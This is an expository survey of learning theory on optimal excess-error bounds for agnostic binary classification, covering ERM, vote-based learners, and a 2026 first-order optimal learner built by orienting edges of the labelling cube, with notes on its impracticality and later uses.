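excess error ≤ C√(τ(d + log(1/δ))/n) + C log⁵(n/d)(d + log(1/δ))/n.

The square-root term has the optimal order. The factor log⁵(n/d) arises because the near-best rules must have excess errors well below τ/log(1/τ), and the algorithm must establish this with only a fraction of the sample in each round. When τ is small, neither requirement can be met, so the proof uses ordinary ERM instead.

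In the running case, log⁵(n/d) is about 66,000, so the second term is 8.6 even with C = 1, and the bound is vacuous. At τ = 0.01, the square-root term exceeds the second term only beyond about 2 × 10¹⁹ examples. DisagreeingExperts is optimal up to constant factors when τ is at least about log¹⁰(n/d)(d + log(1/δ))/n.

Unlike ERM, the algorithm also needs δ as an input, so its guarantee holds only for a failure probability chosen in advance.

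Computing time is a further problem. This step needs two near-best rules that disagree on many examples, whereas ERM searches for a single rule with few mistakes. Even if ERM is fast on a class, Hanneke and colleagues know of no general way to use it to find such a pair.

### A vote with a tie-breaker

Asilis and colleagues dealt with very small τ in 2025 by returning to votes. Their learner has an error of at most

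2.1τ + C√(τ(d + log(1/δ))/n) + C(d + log(1/δ))/n.

ERM has no general bound of this form, even with a larger coefficient of τ, because at τ = 0 such a bound would contradict the lower bound for proper learners.

The construction starts from a simpler one whose error bound has 15τ in place of 2.1τ. The simpler learner divides the sample into three groups and recursively builds many training sets within each. Unlike in Hanneke's scheme, the groups are disjoint, and each step keeps most of a group's data in all the training sets that descend from it. The learner then runs ERM on a random selection of these training sets and takes a majority vote.

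To see where the coefficient comes from, suppose that at least 49% of all the rules err at x. Then at least 49% of the rules in some group err at x. That group holds only a third of all the rules, so at least 23.5% of the rules in the other two groups also err. Now pick one of the three groups at random, then a random rule from the other two. With probability at least 1/13, the chosen rule errs at x and so do at least 49% of the rules in the chosen group. The vote's error is therefore at most 13 times the largest probability of such a joint mistake.

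At τ = 0, this factor only affects a constant. When τ is positive, joint mistakes can include the mistakes of h*, so the bound contains 13τ, and two smaller losses in the proof raise that term to 15τ.

A majority that is nearly unanimous gives a much smaller factor. The improved learner uses three independent parts of the sample:

- It builds a separate collection of ERM rules from each of two parts.
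- From the remaining part, it keeps the examples on which at least 11/243 of the rules in either collection err, or about 4.5%. It runs ERM on these examples to obtain a tie-breaker.
- If at least 232/243 of the rules in both collections give x the same label, or about 95.5%, it uses that label. Otherwise it uses the tie-breaker's prediction.

This classifier can make two kinds of mistake. In the first, both collections are nearly unanimous and wrong. A randomly chosen rule from one collection then errs with probability at least 232/243, so the factor of 13 falls to 243/232, or about 1.05. Once the other losses are included, mistakes of this kind have probability at most 1.09τ plus terms of the ideal order.

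Alternatively, the tie-breaker may be wrong on an example where at least one collection has many wrong rules. Such examples have total probability of order τ + (d + log(1/δ))/n, and the worst-case rate for ERM is good enough on them, as it is in the disagreement region of DisagreeingExperts. The tie-breaker's mistakes on these examples have probability at most τ plus terms of the ideal order. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives a coefficient of about 2.09.

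The bound on the probability of such examples requires more than three groups in the recursive scheme. With three groups, all the rules that err could lie in one group, since 11/243 is less than a third, and the argument about joint mistakes would fail. The improved scheme uses 27 groups, each with 9/243 of the rules, so if 11/243 of the rules err, they must lie in at least two groups.

Unlike DisagreeingExperts, this learner needs only ordinary ERM runs, and their number grows like log n. It is therefore computationally efficient whenever ERM is.

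### Where a coefficient of 2.1 is harmless

An error of 2.1τ plus the ideal terms is an excess error of 1.1τ plus those terms. If τ is at most K(d + log(1/δ))/n for some constant K, the extra 1.1τ is at most 1.1K times the second ideal term, so it changes only the constant and the learner is optimal. This answered Hanneke and colleagues' question of whether every learner might face a higher lower bound when τ is near d/n.

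Once τ is large enough, the extra 1.1τ dominates. The table gives excess errors for d = 10 and n = 100,000, leaving out the terms in δ and setting all constants to 1 except the coefficient of τ.

| Best error τ | ERM's guarantee | Vote with tie-breaker | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 |
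| 0.01 | 0.0031 | 0.0121 | 0.0011 |

The vote's guarantee is smaller than ERM's when τ is below about 0.0012. At τ = 0.01, it is about four times ERM's and exceeds the worst-case rate of 0.01. More data does not help much, because the 1.1τ term stays at 0.011 while the other terms shrink.

Asilis and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. Their final learner builds the vote from one part of the sample, runs DisagreeingExperts on another, and uses the remaining examples to choose between the two classifiers. Its guarantee is the smaller of the two bounds. However, DisagreeingExperts reintroduces the search for disagreeing pairs, so the combined learner is not known to be efficient.

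The combination still left a range of τ without a learner of optimal order, from a large multiple of (d + log(1/δ))/n up to about log¹⁰(n/d) times that quantity. In the running case, log¹⁰(n/d) is about 4 × 10⁹, so with constants set to 1 the range includes every τ above 0.00013. Asilis and colleagues left open whether a refined vote could lower the coefficient from 2.1 to one. In August 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues achieved a coefficient of one for every τ with a different kind of learner.

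## Is there a learner that is optimal at every level of best error?

Yes. The learner that Mathiasen and colleagues published in August 2026 outputs a rule whose true error, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most

τ + C(√(τ(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n)

for every distribution, every n and every δ up to 1/2. Apart from the constant C, this matches the lower bound for all learners at every τ. The learner is deterministic and uses neither τ nor δ. It is generally improper, as it has to be, because every proper learner misses this order on some classes.

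The learner is built from a method for predicting one hidden label given all the others. Most of the proof concerns that simpler task, which involves no probability distribution.

### Predicting one hidden label

Given n points and all but one of their labels, a leave-one-out rule predicts the missing label. Its leave-one-out error is the fraction of the n labels it predicts incorrectly when each is hidden in turn.

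The n points have 2^n possible labellings, which are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. An edge joins any two labellings that differ at exactly one point. When one label is hidden, the visible labels leave two possible labellings, which are the ends of one edge, and a prediction picks one of them. A leave-one-out rule therefore chooses a direction for every edge, as *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) explains. The rule makes a mistake when the edge points away from the true labelling, so its total number of mistakes is that labelling's out-degree, the number of edges pointing away from it.

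For thresholds on two points, the cube is a square. Thresholds produce the labellings (+, +), (−, +) and (−, −), but not (+, −). If we see +1 on the left, only +1 on the right fits a threshold, and if we see −1 on the right, only −1 on the left fits. Both edges at (+, −) should therefore point away from it. The other two edges join labellings that thresholds can produce, and we can point both towards (−, +). The rule then always predicts −1 on the left and +1 on the right.

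| True labelling | Mistakes of the best threshold | Mistakes of the leave-one-out rule |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | 0 | 1 |
| (−, +) | 0 | 0 |
| (−, −) | 0 | 1 |
| (+, −) | 1 | 2 |

The mistakes in the last column add up to four however we direct the edges, because each of the four edges causes one mistake at one of its ends. For n points, the average over all labellings is always n/2 mistakes, the same as for guessing. A good rule can only move mistakes from labellings close to H to labellings far from it.

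When τ = 0, only the labellings that H produces can occur. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that the edges among these can be directed so that every out-degree is at most d, which makes the leave-one-out error at most d/n. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches the argument. When τ > 0, the true labelling can be any corner of the cube, so the rule needs a direction for every edge. If the best rule in H makes ρ(v) mistakes on the labelling v, the aim is an out-degree at v of ρ(v) plus terms of order √(dρ(v)) and d.

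### Sharing each edge between its ends

Mathiasen and colleagues first split each edge fractionally between its two ends. Let T be a random subset of the points that contains each point with probability 1/2. Given a labelling v, they run ERM on the points in T, labelled by v, breaking ties in a fixed order. The weight w(v, i) is the probability that the resulting rule is wrong at point i, given that i is not in T.

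Now let v and v′ be the two ends of an edge, differing only at i. If T leaves out i, ERM receives the same labels from both and returns the same rule. This rule is right at i for one of them and wrong for the other, so

w(v, i) + w(v′, i) = 1.

In the example with two points, suppose the left label is hidden, the right label is −1, and ERM breaks ties in favour of (+, +). Half the time T is empty, and ERM returns (+, +), which predicts +1 on the left. Otherwise T contains the right point, and ERM returns (−, −), which predicts −1 on the left. The edge between (+, −) and (−, −) is therefore shared equally.

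For any set J of points, the weights satisfy

Σ w(v, i) ≤ ρ(v) + R(J),

where the sum runs over i in J and R(J) is the Rademacher average over the points in J, without division by their number. To see why, note that a point is outside T with probability 1/2, so the sum is twice the average number of mistakes that ERM's rule makes on points of J outside T. That number equals its mistakes on points of J inside T plus the difference between the two.

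ERM makes no more mistakes on T than the best rule for all n points does, and on average half of that rule's ρ(v) mistakes fall in T. Doubling this half gives ρ(v) with a coefficient of exactly one. The difference between ERM's mistakes outside and inside T is a sum with random signs, since each point is equally likely to be inside or outside T. Replacing ERM's rule with the rule that has the largest such sum, and doubling again, gives R(J).

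A chaining argument shows that R(J) is at most 60√(d|J|), where d is the VC dimension and |J| is the number of points in J. The leave-one-out argument depends on the VC dimension only through this bound.

### From shares to directions

The weights already define a randomised prediction, which runs ERM on a random half of the other points and uses the resulting rule. When J is all n points, the inequality bounds the number of mistakes by ρ(v) + 60√(dn), which is only the worst-case rate. A better analysis could not make this method optimal, because it is a randomised proper learner. The improvement comes from reassigning edges between labellings.

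Hall's theorem gives a condition under which such a reassignment is possible. Each labelling v has a capacity c(v), the largest number of edges allowed to point away from it. The edges can be directed within these capacities if, for every set U of labellings, the number of edges with both ends in U is at most the sum of the capacities in U.

To count the edges inside U, Mathiasen and colleagues apply the inequality at each v with J restricted to the directions that lead to another member of U. Suppose every labelling in U has about the same distance ρ from H and g neighbours in U. Each edge has two ends, so there are g/2 edges per labelling, and the inequality gives

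g/2 ≤ ρ + 60√(dg).

Because g appears under a square root on the right, g is at most of order ρ + d. Substituting this bound back gives at most ρ + C(√(dρ) + d) edges per labelling. A set of labellings close to H therefore can't have many internal edges, and the Rademacher average only has to cover a few directions instead of all n.

Distances in U can vary, but neighbouring labellings differ in distance by at most one. The full proof weights each labelling by 1/√(ρ(v) + 3601d), which hardly changes along an edge, and reaches the same conclusion. Hall's theorem then gives directions with an out-degree of at most

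ρ(v) + 120√(dρ(v)) + 7202d.

Dividing by n turns this into a bound on the leave-one-out error. If p is the lowest sample error of any rule in H, the bound is

p + 120√(dp/n) + 7202d/n.

### What earlier orientations lacked

Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, had already directed the edges of the whole cube. Mathiasen and colleagues report that this orientation has an out-degree of at most 15(ρ(v) + d). This bound has the optimal order when ρ(v) is at most about d, but for larger ρ(v) it allows fifteen times as many mistakes as the best rule makes, however large the sample. In 2025, Dughmi, Kalayci and York reduced the coefficient of ρ(v) to one, but their extra term, half the Rademacher average over all n points, gives only the worst-case rate.

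The table compares the resulting bounds on the leave-one-out error for d = 10 when the best rule errs on 1% of the sample. If we replace the constant 60 with 5, from the earlier chain with larger steps, the proof by Mathiasen and colleagues gives 10 and 52 instead of 120 and 7202.

| Orientation | n = 100,000 | n = 10 million | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Dughmi, Kalayci and York, with constant 5 | 0.035 | 0.0125 | 0.0103 |
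| Mathiasen and colleagues, with constant 60 | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.0113 |
| Mathiasen and colleagues, with constant 5 | 0.025 | 0.0111 | 0.0101 |

With the published constants, the new bound is worse than Long's at n = 100,000 and becomes better at about 750,000 examples. With the smaller constant, it is the best of the bounds at all three sample sizes.

Mathiasen and colleagues wanted to combine the strengths of these two earlier results, but at first doubted that the required inequality could hold. They used GPT-5.5 Pro to study thresholds and intervals, and in automated runs the same model suggested an argument for classes of VC dimension 1. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, then helped with axis-parallel rectangles. These cases led the researchers to the argument with random halves. They later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the inequality without a hint for its proof, and more detailed hints for the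 rest of the theorem. In 11 of 16 runs, it produced an essentially correct proof outline for the inequality and completed the remaining steps, taking about two hours per run on average.

### From one hidden label to new examples

A leave-one-out bound also bounds a learner's expected error on new data. The training sample and one new example are n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the new one. The expected error on the new example therefore equals the expected leave-one-out error averaged over all n + 1 examples.

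A bound on the average error is a weak guarantee against rare failures. If the average error is d/n, Markov's inequality only shows that the error is at most d/(δn) with probability 1 − δ. When δ is one in a million, this is a million times d/n, whereas the optimal bound adds only log(1/δ)/n, or about 14/n, to d/n. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) shows that such failures can occur, by constructing a valid choice of directions for τ = 0 that has constant error with probability of order 1/n.

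Aden-Ali and colleagues solved this for τ = 0 in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) by averaging the predictions of rules trained on successively longer parts of the sample. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a form of the result in which a leave-one-out error of at most K/n at every n leads to a learner that needs on the order of (K + log(1/δ))/ε examples. An agnostic version by Dughmi and co-authors, described in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025), adds on the order of log(1/(εδ))/ε² examples. This added number includes an unnecessary log(1/ε) term and does not shrink as τ decreases.

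In Mathiasen and colleagues' adaptation of the averaging, the learner first averages its prediction over all orders of the points, because the directions on the cube may depend on the order. The result is a score q between −1 and 1. A randomised classifier can use this score by predicting +1 with probability (1 + q)/2.

Let m be n/3, rounded down. The learner computes one score from the first m examples, another from the first m + 1, and so on up to the first 2m − 1, and averages these m scores. In the running case, it averages 33,333 scores, each computed from between 33,333 and 66,665 examples.

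The proof tests each score on the example just after its training examples. Two arguments about the average error over these m tests link the leave-one-out bound to the true error.

When we go forwards through the sample, each score is tested on an example that was not used to build it. Given the earlier examples, the expected test error is therefore the score's true error. The differences between test error and true error tend to cancel over the m tests, so the average test error stays close to the average true error of the scores, which is also the true error of the averaged score.

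Going backwards, suppose we know which examples are the first t + 1 but not their order. Each is equally likely to be the last, and the score trained on the other t does not depend on the order of those t. The expected test error is therefore exactly the leave-one-out error on the t + 1 examples, which the cube argument bounds. Again, the differences tend to cancel.

In both directions, each difference is zero on average given the earlier terms, so the running sum is a martingale. Freedman's inequality, which extends Bernstein's inequality to such sequences, bounds this sum. To keep the variance small, the proof subtracts from each test error the mistake of the best rule h* on the same example. The variance of this difference is at most the sum of the two error rates, so the confidence terms are of order √(τ log(1/δ)/n) + log(1/δ)/n, and the coefficient of τ remains one.

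The first score already uses a third of the sample, which avoids bringing back the logarithm. The leave-one-out bound for t examples contains a term of order d/t, and averaging this term over all t from 1 to n would give d log(n)/n. For t between m and 2m, every such term is at most of order d/n. Zou needs only the worst-case rate and can start from the empty sample, because the average of √(d/t) over all t is about 2√(d/n).

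### Choosing a cut-off for the score

The learner still has to turn the averaged score into a rule that outputs +1 or −1. Taking the sign of the score could nearly double the error. For example, at a point with label +1 and score −0.02, a classifier that randomises according to the score is wrong 51% of the time, but the sign is always wrong.

Instead, the learner uses the last third of the sample to choose a cut-off, and predicts +1 wherever the score is at least that high. At least one cut-off has error no higher than the randomised classifier's. To see this, draw a cut-off uniformly between −1 and 1. It predicts +1 at a point with score q with probability (1 + q)/2, just as the randomised classifier does, so the average error over all cut-offs equals the randomised classifier's error.

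ERM on the remaining examples finds a cut-off that is nearly as good. Because these classifiers threshold a fixed score, ERM has no extra logarithm at any τ, so this step preserves the optimal order. ERM only has to try the scores of the remaining examples as cut-offs, plus the rule that always predicts −1.

### What the theorem is worth in practice

With the constants from the proof, the excess error is at most

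2 × 10⁸ (√(τ(d + log(48/δ))/n) + (d + log(48/δ))/n).

For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this bound falls below one only when n exceeds 3.4 billion, even if τ = 0. At τ = 0.01, a useful bound requires about 7 × 10¹⁵ examples. ERM's relative deviation bound limits its excess error to 0.0106 at n = 100,000. If we compare only the proven bounds at τ = 0.01, ERM's remains smaller until n reaches about 10^(7 × 10¹⁵).

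Better constants would help, as the leave-one-out bound shows, but the learner would still be impractical to run. The cube has 1,024 labellings and 5,120 edges for ten points, and about 10^30,103 labellings for 100,000 points. The construction takes the first suitable set of directions from a list of all possible sets, and the learner needs such a set for every training length and every order of the points. Mathiasen and colleagues give no efficient implementation.

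In November 2026, Zou found a way to avoid the cube, but the method loses the first-order bound. To score a point x, it draws a probability β uniformly between 0 and 1/2 and flips each visible label with probability β. It then computes the fewest mistakes any rule in H can make when x has the label −1, and subtracts the fewest when x has the label +1. The score is the average of this difference over β and the flips. Calculating it exactly still requires going through all 2^(n−1) possible sets of flipped labels.

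The leave-one-out error of Zou's score is exactly p + R/2, where p is again the lowest sample error and R is the Rademacher average on the n points. No leave-one-out rule can improve on this for every labelling. Averaged over all labellings, every such rule makes n/2 mistakes and the best member of H makes n(1 − R)/2, so the rule's error rate exceeds that of the best member by R/2 on average. A first-order rule therefore has to do better than Zou's score on labellings close to H and worse on others.

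Zou designed the learner for classes whose rules may be undefined at some points, where an undefined prediction counts as a mistake. Uniform convergence can fail for these classes, and ERM is not guaranteed to learn them, but the learner attains the worst-case rate √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

For ordinary classes, the theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues determines how the optimal excess error depends on τ, d, n and δ, up to a constant factor, including in the range of τ that earlier work had left open. One learner attains the optimal order at every τ, so not knowing τ in advance increases the excess error by at most a constant factor.

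The cube argument does not extend directly to more than two labels. In *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) explain that the direct extension leads to a complexity measure that can be infinite even for learnable classes. They still compare the learner with the best rule at a coefficient of one, but replace the cube with a short list of plausible labels for each x. Their bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

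### A first-order learner as a component

A learner that is impractical to run can still be used in another proof. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) uses one to study what happens when the unlabelled data are fixed before the task is known. Its example is an email provider that has an archive of messages and may later want to detect spam, phishing or urgent ones. In this setting, the constants in a guarantee may depend on the distribution of x, but the guarantee must hold for every way of labelling the messages.

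This freedom doesn't improve the worst-case rate. In the lower bound with d coins, x is always uniform over the same d points and only the labels change, so the rate remains √(d/n). The situation changes if the learner only has to compete with (1 + λ)τ for some fixed λ between 0 and 1. If the best spam filter errs on 1% of messages and λ = 0.1, the target is 1.1%. The best possible average error above this target is then of order

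d′/(λn),

apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with n at a speed that depends on the distribution of x. Here d′ is the VC-eluder dimension, the largest block size for which there is an infinite sequence of blocks of points such that H can still shatter each block after the labels of all earlier blocks are fixed.

The dimension d′ can be much smaller than d. Suppose H contains every rule that labels ten special points arbitrarily and all other points −1, and also every rule that assigns +1 to a single natural number and −1 elsewhere. The special points give d = 10, but they can supply only finitely many blocks, so d′ = 1.

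Devale and colleagues construct their learner in three stages, each with about a third of the sample:

1. Take many small subsamples of the first part. A good rule h makes few mistakes, so some subsamples contain none of them. The rules in H that fit such a subsample still include h, and once the sample is large enough they usually form a simpler class, with dimension d′ on the points that actually occur.
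2. The learner can't tell which subsamples are free of h's mistakes. It therefore considers every subsample that some rule in H fits perfectly, and trains a first-order learner on the second part of the data within the corresponding smaller class.
3. Combine the resulting classifiers with weights that fall exponentially with their mistakes on the third part.

Let a be the true error of h, let m be the number of examples in the second part, and let z = d′/m. The first-order learner's average error in a suitable class is at most a + B√(az) + Bz, where B is a constant. For any s > 0,

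B√(az) ≤ sa + B²z/(4s).

The proof takes s = λ/16. The term sa is then a small part of the permitted λa, and the rest is of order z/λ, which is the required rate.

A learner with only the worst-case guarantee would have √z in place of √(az), and this step would fail because √z doesn't shrink with a, so no fixed fraction of a can bound it. For a = 0.01, z = 10⁻⁶, λ = 0.1 and B = 1, the first-order term is 0.0001. The inequality splits it into a part proportional to a, which is 0.00006, and a part of order z/λ, which is 0.00004. The worst-case term √z is 0.001, sixteen times the part proportional to a, and it would stay at 0.001 even if a were zero.

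The lower-order term in the first-order bound also affects the final rate. Using DisagreeingExperts as the component would multiply that rate by a power of log(n/d′), a factor the newer learner removes.

Devale and colleagues use the leave-one-out rule instead of the final theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues. In the example with ten special points, suppose x is always a natural number. Samples then contain no information about the special points, so every smaller class still shatters all ten and has VC dimension 10. A bound in terms of that dimension would have 10 where the rate requires 1. The leave-one-out rule depends only on how H labels the points the rule is given, so the special points don't affect its bound. Because the result concerns average error, the proof needs only the argument with n + 1 interchangeable examples, not the martingale steps or the cut-off.
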